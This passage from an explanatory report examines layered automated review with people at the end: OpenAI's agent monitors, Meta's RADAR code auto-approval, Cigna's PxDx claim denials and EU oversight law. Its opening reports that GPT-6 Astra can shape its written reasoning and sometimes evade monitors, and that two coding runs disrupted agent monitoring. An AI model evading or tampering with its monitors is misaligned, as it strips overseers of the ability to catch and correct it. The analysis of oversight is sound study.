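The monitoring now has several tiers. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and escalate possible problems to more capable automated investigators. These review the whole sequence of events, and people receive alerts only after that. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

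Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's chain of weapons classifiers adds only about 1%, but it covers a much narrower set of problems and does not have to investigate long sequences of actions.

In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, that the monitor catches less of Astra's misbehaviour, or both. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to measure what share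 of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches.

The agent also must not be able to interfere with its monitor. In October, OpenAI revised a review check after two internal coding runs disrupted the monitoring of agents' behaviour. No automatic system stopped either run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

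## Meta's automated review of low-risk code changes

Auto mode and Auto-review check an agent's actions while it works, whereas code review takes place before finished code joins the main codebase. At most software companies, a second programmer reads each change, comments on it, and approves or rejects it. Programmers used this direct human review long before AI wrote code.

Meta now produces more code than its reviewers can read promptly, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Over a year, the amount of code per change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer now produces about three times as much code. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents.

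Other companies describe the same shortage. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it has an interest in these answers.

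In May 2026, Meta described its response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). "Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change, and a change "lands" when it joins the main codebase. RADAR lands changes that pass a series of checks and leaves the rest to people. All the results for RADAR come from Meta, which has not released the underlying data.

### One AI-written change, from proposal to landing

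Suppose RACER, a Meta tool that generates code changes from prepared instructions called runbooks, proposes deleting a function that no other code uses.

RADAR first checks whether the change is eligible. The runbook must have a good record and must not have used up its daily quota. The change goes to a person if it touches open-source code, needs additional reviewers, or affects systems covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

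The next step is the Diff Risk Score, which Meta (2025) describes as a prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault in a live product. The score comes from a language model that learned from past changes, some of which had caused incidents (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). The model learned to label each change 0 or 1, and the score is based on the probability it gives to each digit (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). A change that resembles past changes that caused incidents gets a high score, but one that would fail in a new way may get a low one.

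A second language model then reads the code. It looks for signs of safety, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgment. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10 for every part of the change, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

If the automatic tests also pass, RADAR lands the change after a delay. A person can still reject it during that time, but human review is no longer required.

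A failure at any point sends the change to a human reviewer. Unlike in Claude Code's auto mode, one objection is enough, so fewer dangerous changes get through but people receive more false alarms. In a recent week, only 26% of changes passed RADAR's first set of checks for human-written code. Meta does not measure how many of the changes sent to people had anything wrong with them.

### Percentile thresholds and the 60-day record

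RADAR compares each risk score with a percentile. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, but these are typical:

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify |
|---|---|
| Runbook with an established safety record | Safest 50% |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% |
| Person | Safest 5% |

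Changes written by people face the strictest threshold, probably because a runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly, while a programmer's changes are harder to predict. Some tools rewrite code by a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere. Their changes can skip both the risk score and the language model, because engineers have already reviewed the rule. One organisation has set such a loose threshold for bots that it relies on the language model's review instead of the score.

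A percentile cutoff fixes the share of changes that qualify, not how risky they can be. If every change at Meta became twice as risky and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half would still qualify.

A faulty runbook can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. RADAR therefore checks each runbook's record over the previous 60 days and gives it a daily quota of between 10 and 2,000 changes. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the runbook has landed more changes. A runbook that landed 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident could still have an incident rate of 1 in 200. At 2,000 changes a day, a clean record would make any rate above about 1 in 40,000 unlikely. The record becomes less informative if someone changes the runbook or the model behind it.

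### What Meta reports

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720, or 62%. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

RADAR has handled up to 25,000 changes in a day, which is good evidence that a large company can run such a system. If a human review takes ten minutes and RADAR replaced one for every change it landed, it saved about 55,000 hours in total.

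The reversal and incident rates are harder to interpret, partly because Meta calculated them over all reviewed changes, including the 38% that RADAR did not land. If those changes never landed, they could not have caused harm. Counting only landed changes would then raise RADAR's rates by a factor of 1.6, to a little over half the normal rate for reversals and about 1/31 of the normal rate for incidents. If people reviewed and landed those changes instead, they deserve some of the credit for the low rates.

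Meta also relaxed a main risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.3% of eligible changes. Meta concludes that this did not reduce safety. However, the rates it gives combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the switch, so they cannot show whether incidents became more common.

Meta reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so Meta may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If it means they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

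### How selection produces low incident rates

The changes RADAR handles would cause fewer incidents even if its review were no better than a person's, because it picks the safest changes. Abreu and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be by applying an earlier version of the risk score to past changes. The half scored as riskiest had caused 84.6% of incidents and the safest half 15.4%, a rate about 5.5 times lower, even though Meta had reviewed both halves the same way. With the best language model they tested, the difference would have been about eightfold.

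RADAR selects far more narrowly than that. Many of its changes come from the safest 20% or 5%, from sources with clean records, and from outside the most sensitive code. The language model then removes any that look doubtful. These filters could plausibly account for the whole fiftyfold difference.

Meta's researchers acknowledge much of this. They did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they warn that unmeasured differences could influence the results. The eligibility rules and the mix of changes also shifted during the rollout. They estimated the time savings by comparing trends between groups, which assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They did not publish the full model for this comparison.

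The paper also notes that its measures of safety are incomplete. Developers may fix a fault before it becomes an incident, and they sometimes reverse a harmless change as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem.

Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This suggests that human review would have added little to RADAR. But it is an opinion about what reviewers would have done, and it covers only incidents, not the smaller faults that make up most of what reviewers find.

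### A trial that could settle the comparison

Meta could test RADAR by also sending a random share of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers. The changes with and without human review would then be of the same kinds, so any difference in reversals or incidents beyond chance would come from the human review.

The company has already run a similar trial on high-risk changes. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% to get an extra expert reviewer and a warning before landing. Developers abandoned 13% more of these changes than in the other half, and reviewers made 6% more comments. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.6% higher, while processing time was only 0.45% longer. The trial measured signs of better review rather than incidents, but it shows that Meta can randomise review without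 slowing its developers much.

A trial of RADAR would need more changes because faults in them are rare. If developers reverse 1% of the changes RADAR lands, Meta would need about 35,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8% under human review. At ten minutes each, the human reviews would take about 5,800 hours, roughly a tenth of the time RADAR may have saved.

Incident rates would be much harder to compare. If RADAR's changes caused one incident per 50,000 and human review halved that rate, each group would need more than two million changes to detect the difference. Planting known faults in test changes would be faster and would show how often RADAR and human reviewers each catch them.

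Even if people were better reviewers than models, having them read every low-risk change might not be worth the cost. At an invented rate of one incident per 50,000 changes, the 331,720 changes would cause about seven incidents. Human review of all of them would cost $3.3 million at $60 an hour, or about $500,000 per incident, even if reviewers caught every one. Meta's case for RADAR therefore depends more on how rare serious faults are among the changes it selects than on whether models review better than people.

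### Human, mixed and agent-only review in open source

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements using 1.02 million pull requests from 207 public GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. Each project had gone through three periods: one without generative AI reviewers, one with language models that commented on code, and one with agents that could also look up context and run tools.

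They measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of code. For quality, they counted six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, or a decision that took more than two days. The table covers the third period and divides the projects by how they adopted AI. Each cell gives the speed rank, with ties, and the share of pull requests with at least one warning sign.

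| Form of review | Gradual adoption | Early, heavy use of language models | Rapid adoption of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 3rd, 75% | 1st, 74% | 2nd, 71% |
| Agent starts the review | 2nd, 78% | 1st, 84% | 1st, 80% |
| Several agents | 1st, 83% | 1st, 83% | 1st, 82% |
| Agent joins later | 3rd, 84% | 2nd, 84% | 2nd, 83% |

No form of review that involved AI consistently beat review by people alone on both speed and quality. Reviews that agents started, or that involved several agents, were faster in two of the three groups but had more warning signs in all three.

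The speed advantage may be partly due to the measure, which divides waiting time by the size of the pull request. If two pull requests each wait one day, the larger one scores as faster. Agents tended to handle larger changes in the same two groups where their reviews looked faster. Some of the gain is probably real, though, because decisions that took more than two days were also less common with these forms of review in both groups, and that measure does not depend on size.

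The quality result depends mostly on one warning sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of pull requests that only people reviewed and 53% of those that involved agents. Any project where one AI reviewer comments on everything will show this sign automatically. Relying on one reviewer is a reasonable concern because a single model will repeat its blind spots, but Zhong and colleagues did not count the defects that each form of review missed, so their results do not show that people catch more.

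The study also had no separate group for reviews by agents alone. In most of the reviews that agents started or shared, the agents inspected the code and a person added one short comment. One reviewer said they could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged the fix.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent-only group. The study covers 2,456 pull requests on projects with AI-generated code, all of which had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. The table combines the study's three mixed groups.

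| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People and agents | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Among pull requests with a decision, projects merged 77% after mixed review, 76% after human review, and 56% after review by agents alone. When open pull requests are also counted, mixed review has a slightly lower merge rate than human review, but only because more of its pull requests were still open.

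Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute the low merge rate of pull requests reviewed only by agents partly to unhelpful comments. In 60% of the 98 such pull requests that projects abandoned, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords linked to important problems. But they left merged pull requests out of this analysis, and those may have had equally poor comments. Maintainers may also have ignored pull requests that did not interest them, leaving these unmerged with an agent as the only reviewer. A low merge rate could also be a good sign if the rejected code was bad.

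Review by agents alone is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, while people alone reviewed 8.1%. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, so some people who appeared to be reviewing code were directing the work.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should go further and replace human review with checks by agents. It claims that agents can find defects and spread knowledge at lower cost, and that mandatory human review of AI-written code delays delivery while giving only an appearance of assurance. The reviewer who approved a fix for a bug they could not reproduce fits that description. But the argument holds only if agents catch what careful people would catch, and neither RADAR's incident rates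 nor the GitHub studies measure that.

People also learn about a codebase by reviewing changes to it. Meta's researchers think RADAR currently takes away little of this learning, because the changes it reviews differ from those people usually review, but they expect this may change as automation expands.

### Responsibility for changes that no one else reads

For human-written code, RADAR leaves the decision to ship with the author. A change that passes the first set of checks can land immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterward. If it also passes a stricter set, it needs no human review. In either case, the author can choose to wait for a reviewer.

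Meta limits who can use this option. Authors must have a suitable technical role or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and software engineering interns must have worked there for at least 60 days. Each author must also be linked to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. Blocklists exclude certain files and phrases, and people still review code covered by financial-reporting law because the company may have to show who approved a change.

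A bot's change has no author who can answer for it in this way. The closest equivalents are the engineers who approved its source and anyone who could have rejected the change during the delay. They can explain why they trusted the runbook, but perhaps not why a particular change looked safe. That may or may not be enough where the law requires human oversight.

According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the person who started an agent in an open-source project is most often the only one who examines its pull request. That person therefore judges work they requested, without the second opinion that code review normally provides.

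Automatic approval is now spreading beyond Meta. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot can approve pull requests as well as comment on them. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, has its own version of RADAR called GreenLight, which approves changes from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May and limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, because the system relies on trust in the author.

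## Health insurance denials: a doctor's signature on an automated decision

Meta's RADAR approves code changes that look safe and leaves the rest to people. Some American health insurers have handled certain claims in a similar way for more than a decade. Software pays the claims that fit the company's rules, and a doctor decides on the others. The best-documented example is Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people.

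In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article reported with The Capitol Forum and based on internal records and interviews with former staff. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and the lawsuit that followed has not reached trial.

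### A matching rule with a doctor at the end

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Its staff listed certain tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which the company considers each one acceptable. When a claim is for a listed procedure, software checks whether the diagnosis is one of those accepted. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; if not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

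PxDx is a matching rule, not a language model, and Cigna (2025) denies in its court filings that PxDx is even an "algorithm". The case is still relevant to human review because it is a form of tiered review in which the final reviewer is a person with the authority to overrule the software. That person can also consult the patient's medical record, which the software never reads.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified.

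The PxDx system made small claims worth denying. Previously, a nurse and a doctor reviewed each claim before a denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, the company considered adding to the PxDx list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that the system would deny more than 17,800 claims for the test a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the old review would have cost.

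### Why the doctors could not have read the files

One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in the same period. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

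In Claude Code, the testers could have read each command, but they were careless and mostly did not stop the dangerous ones. Cigna's doctors, however, had too many claims to review each one carefully. Better training or more conscientious doctors would have made little difference unless the company had also cut the number of claims per doctor.

A reviewer who signs every denial adds nothing to the software's accuracy. The records don't show how often medical directors overruled PxDx, which would be the most direct evidence of whether they exercised judgment.

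### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company told ProPublica that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The company argues that they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

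This is a serious argument for simple cases. If a policy covers a scan only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm the mismatch. But that confirms only that the software applied the rule correctly, not whether the patient had a good reason for the scan that the diagnosis code left out.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling contains no findings about what Cigna's doctors did.

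Cigna argued that it met the requirement for a doctor's decision because doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument, since the health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He also reasoned that at 1.2 seconds a request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

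Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients particular benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. So a denial can be correct under the policy and still break a promise that a doctor would judge the case.

Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue these claims. A Cigna medical officer said that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that in other lawsuits, too, insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim and patients struggle to prove otherwise.

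A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request to represent a wider class of patients, with the last reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

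### The moral crumple zone

A person who signs a decision without real control over it can end up taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that blaming them hid the role of the people who had designed the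 controls and run the plant.

Cigna's medical directors fit this description only in part. They had more control over a single claim than the operators had over the reactor, because a doctor could presumably have refused to sign. They had much less control over the volume of claims and the list that produced the denials. Their names appeared on the letters and sometimes in the press.

In court, however, the defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors. Cigna also relied on the doctors' involvement as its defence, which is another way a nominal reviewer can protect a system. If Drozd's reasoning holds, a doctor's signature will not protect Cigna, and responsibility will stay with the company that designed the process.

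### California's rule on who may deny

In September 2024, the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which its backers call the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The law, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The law's definition of such software covers simple tools such as PxDx as well as language models, and the ban applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

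In practice, the law allows software to approve claims, but only a clinician may deny them. The law does not expressly permit software to approve claims, and one sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which might seem to include approvals. But that sentence refers to an older provision that restricts only denials and modifications, and another provision allows an insurer's other staff to approve requests.

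Much of this rule predates the new law. The patients who sued Cigna in 2023 relied on the older provision, which already allowed only clinicians to issue denials. If their allegations are true, doctors signed denials in bulk even though the law required a qualified person to decide, so requiring a human decision did not ensure a careful review.

The new law is more specific about the clinician's review, which must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their medical history. Each written denial to a doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which makes the decision easier to challenge. Naming the professional could also make them more of a moral crumple zone if the insurer still decides how many claims they must handle in a day.

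Insurers must periodically review how their tools perform and open the tools to inspection. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats these duties as guidance. Inspecting a tool can reveal a bad matching list, but it can't show whether a doctor opened the file before signing.

A decision before treatment is due within five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat, but there is no minimum time for a review. An insurer with too few doctors can meet the deadlines by giving each claim less attention.

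NFP, a benefits consultancy, reported in 2025 that legislatures in several other states were considering bills on AI in coverage decisions.

### What the one-sided rule does to errors

An invented example shows which claims people review under the rule. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, 9,000 valid and 1,000 invalid. Software flags 450 valid claims and 800 invalid ones, and pays the rest. Suppose also that a clinician who reads the files corrects 90% of the mistaken flags and upholds all other flags.

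| Who decides on the 1,250 flagged claims | Clinicians' time | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | None | 450 | 200 |
| Clinician, at 1.2 seconds each | 25 minutes | 450 | 200 |
| Clinician, at five minutes each | 104 hours | 45 | 200 |

In the second row, the clinician upholds every flag. Careful review prevents 405 wrongful denials and takes about 15 minutes for each one prevented. Reading the other 8,750 claims would take another 729 hours and could prevent at most 200 wrongful approvals, which is more than three and a half hours for each. Under the rule, clinicians therefore spend their time on the cases where it helps patients most.

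It also makes sense to leave wrongful approvals to the software because the insurer pays for them and so usually has a strong reason to find them. When a claim is wrongly denied, the patient pays. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica about the temptation to deny everything and see which claims come back on appeal.

Wrongful approvals raise the cost of insurance, and the doctor who led the creation of PxDx says it was also meant to stop payment for treatment that could hurt patients. But when the review comes after treatment, a refusal cannot undo any harm to that patient and can only discourage doctors from ordering the same treatment again.

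The rule is weak because the denials in the last two rows can look the same from outside. Whether the clinician took 1.2 seconds or five minutes, the letter carries a clinician's name and cites a policy. The 1.2-second denial would not satisfy California's requirement to consider the patient's history and circumstances, but someone would have to detect it. Software that writes a fluent, individual explanation for each denial could make detection harder and a hurried clinician more willing to sign.

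Careful review need not be prohibitively expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. If a proper review still costs a few hundred dollars, as it did before PxDx, the insurer would save money by paying many small claims without reviewing them. Those patients would benefit from the rule even though no clinician looked at their cases.

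### What appeals can and cannot reveal

An appeal gives a patient a second chance at human review, but few patients use it. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, patients would appeal about 15,000 of 300,000 denials, and the rest would stand.

In a 2023 letter to Cigna, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a much higher error rate in a related process. ProPublica reported that about 80% of certain denials of prior authorisation (the insurer's consent before treatment) were reversed. Rodgers argued that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was leaving patients to pay for care that their insurance should cover.

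The 80% figure comes from a different kind of review, and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so it is not an error rate for PxDx. Appeal statistics also miss most of the possible harm because they leave out patients who never appeal. If 80% of the 15,000 appeals succeeded, 12,000 patients would get their money. If just one in 20 of the other denials were wrong, more than 14,000 patients would pay bills they did not owe.

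An insurer or regulator could measure the error rate among denials that nobody appealed by having independent doctors read the full records for a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. At five minutes a file, one doctor could read the sample in about 33 hours. The insurer or regulator could then check logs of which files the original reviewers opened, and for how long, to see whether the errors came from hard cases or from denials that nobody had examined.

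## European law on human oversight and automated decisions

Three European Union laws require a person to take part in some automated decisions, each at a different point. The AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems in use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. The Digital Services Act lets online platforms moderate content automatically but requires people to take part in handling user complaints.

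A chain of models with a person at the end could satisfy the AI Act if that person can also review the cases the models cleared. Under the GDPR, every significant decision that no person makes needs a specific legal ground. Under the Digital Services Act, models may make the initial decision, but they may not decide complaints alone.

### When the AI Act's oversight rule applies

The AI Act's human oversight rule, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products already covered by EU safety law. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or scoring a person's credit. Writing software is not on the list, so Article 14 does not generally cover coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

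The rule was due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

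Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so a company cannot avoid the classification that way. Splitting the system into several small models does not avoid it either, because models that together materially influence a decision about a person count as one system.

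Suppose one model extracts facts from job applications, a second scores the applicants, and a third chooses which of them a recruiter sees. The whole chain would be high-risk, even if the first model would be exempt on its own. A tool that only converts files to another format could fall outside the high-risk category if it is separable from the chain and does not influence how anyone assesses the applicants.

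A system may also be exempt if it only improves work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a letter after the recruiter has made the decision. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, which would include Article 14.

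### What Article 14 would require of a chain

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, which includes the July amendments, lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each would mean for tiered review.

| Overseers must be able to | What a chain of models would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for each tier and access to cases that the models cleared |
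| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and warnings for reviewers |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reason for each escalation as well as a score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | A way to open and change any case, including cleared ones |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop that covers every tier and deals with unfinished cases |

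Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a chain could comply. The difficulty is giving the reviewer the power to override outputs. In the invented chain described earlier, 49 of 10,000 cases reached a person. If the reviewer could not open the other 9,951, it would be hard to argue that they could reverse the output "in any particular situation".

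A provider could reply that overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". A random sample and a stop button might be enough when little is at stake, but probably not when a system refuses job applications, because a stop button does not help an applicant who has already been rejected.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. Awareness alone may change little, since Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That gives a regulator more to examine, such as whether reviewers had enough time.

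### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Models can search the images and discard weak matches first, but a second model cannot replace either person.

Suppose a system produces 120 matches, 20 right and 100 wrong. Each checker rejects 80% of the wrong matches and 5% of the right ones.

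| Check | Wrong matches acted on | Right matches kept |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 19 |
| Two people with independent errors | 4 | 18 |
| Second person copies the first | 20 | 19 |

The second person checks only the 39 matches that the first one confirmed, so the total rises from 120 checks to 159. This is little extra work for preventing 16 false identifications. But the benefit disappears if the second person simply accepts the first one's answer, so it matters that the two check separately.

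The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

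The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

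The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

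The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company cannot make such decisions freely and wait for people to object.

### A case that no person ever sees

Suppose a bank uses a chain of models on 1,000 loan applications. The models approve 600, refuse 250 and send 150 to loan officers with a recommendation on each. One officer reads each file before deciding, while another signs whatever the models recommend.

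| What happens | Applications | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse, and nobody looks | 250 | Yes |
| Models approve, and nobody looks | 600 | Probably, since a loan contract has legal effects |
| An officer weighs the file and decides | 75 | Probably not |
| An officer signs the recommendation | 75 | Possibly, by the reasoning in the SCHUFA case |

The 250 refusals are the clearest problem. Adding more models would not help, because a refusal that three models have checked is still solely automated. Human decisions on other applications would not help either, because Article 22 protects each applicant separately.

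The bank could keep its chain if one of the exceptions applied. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person at the end of the chain would then review the refusals that applicants challenge as well as the cases in which the models had low confidence.

The fourth row is less certain. The SCHUFA case involved three parties, and the Court relied partly on the gap that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the final decision. That reason is weaker for a bank that runs its own models, because it can explain them. The other reason, that a company could avoid the rule by calling the model's verdict preparatory, applies equally within one bank. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority said AI systems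 often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do.

The Court did not set a rate of agreement above which a person relies too strongly on a model. A high rate would not by itself show that an officer signs decisions without reviewing them, and the same is true of the approval rates in Claude Code.

Article 22 also covers software that the AI Act leaves out. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, while Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data. A European insurer's use of a matching rule like Cigna's PxDx could therefore fall under Article 22 even if the rule did not count as AI. Diagnosis codes are health data, and solely automated decisions may use health data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

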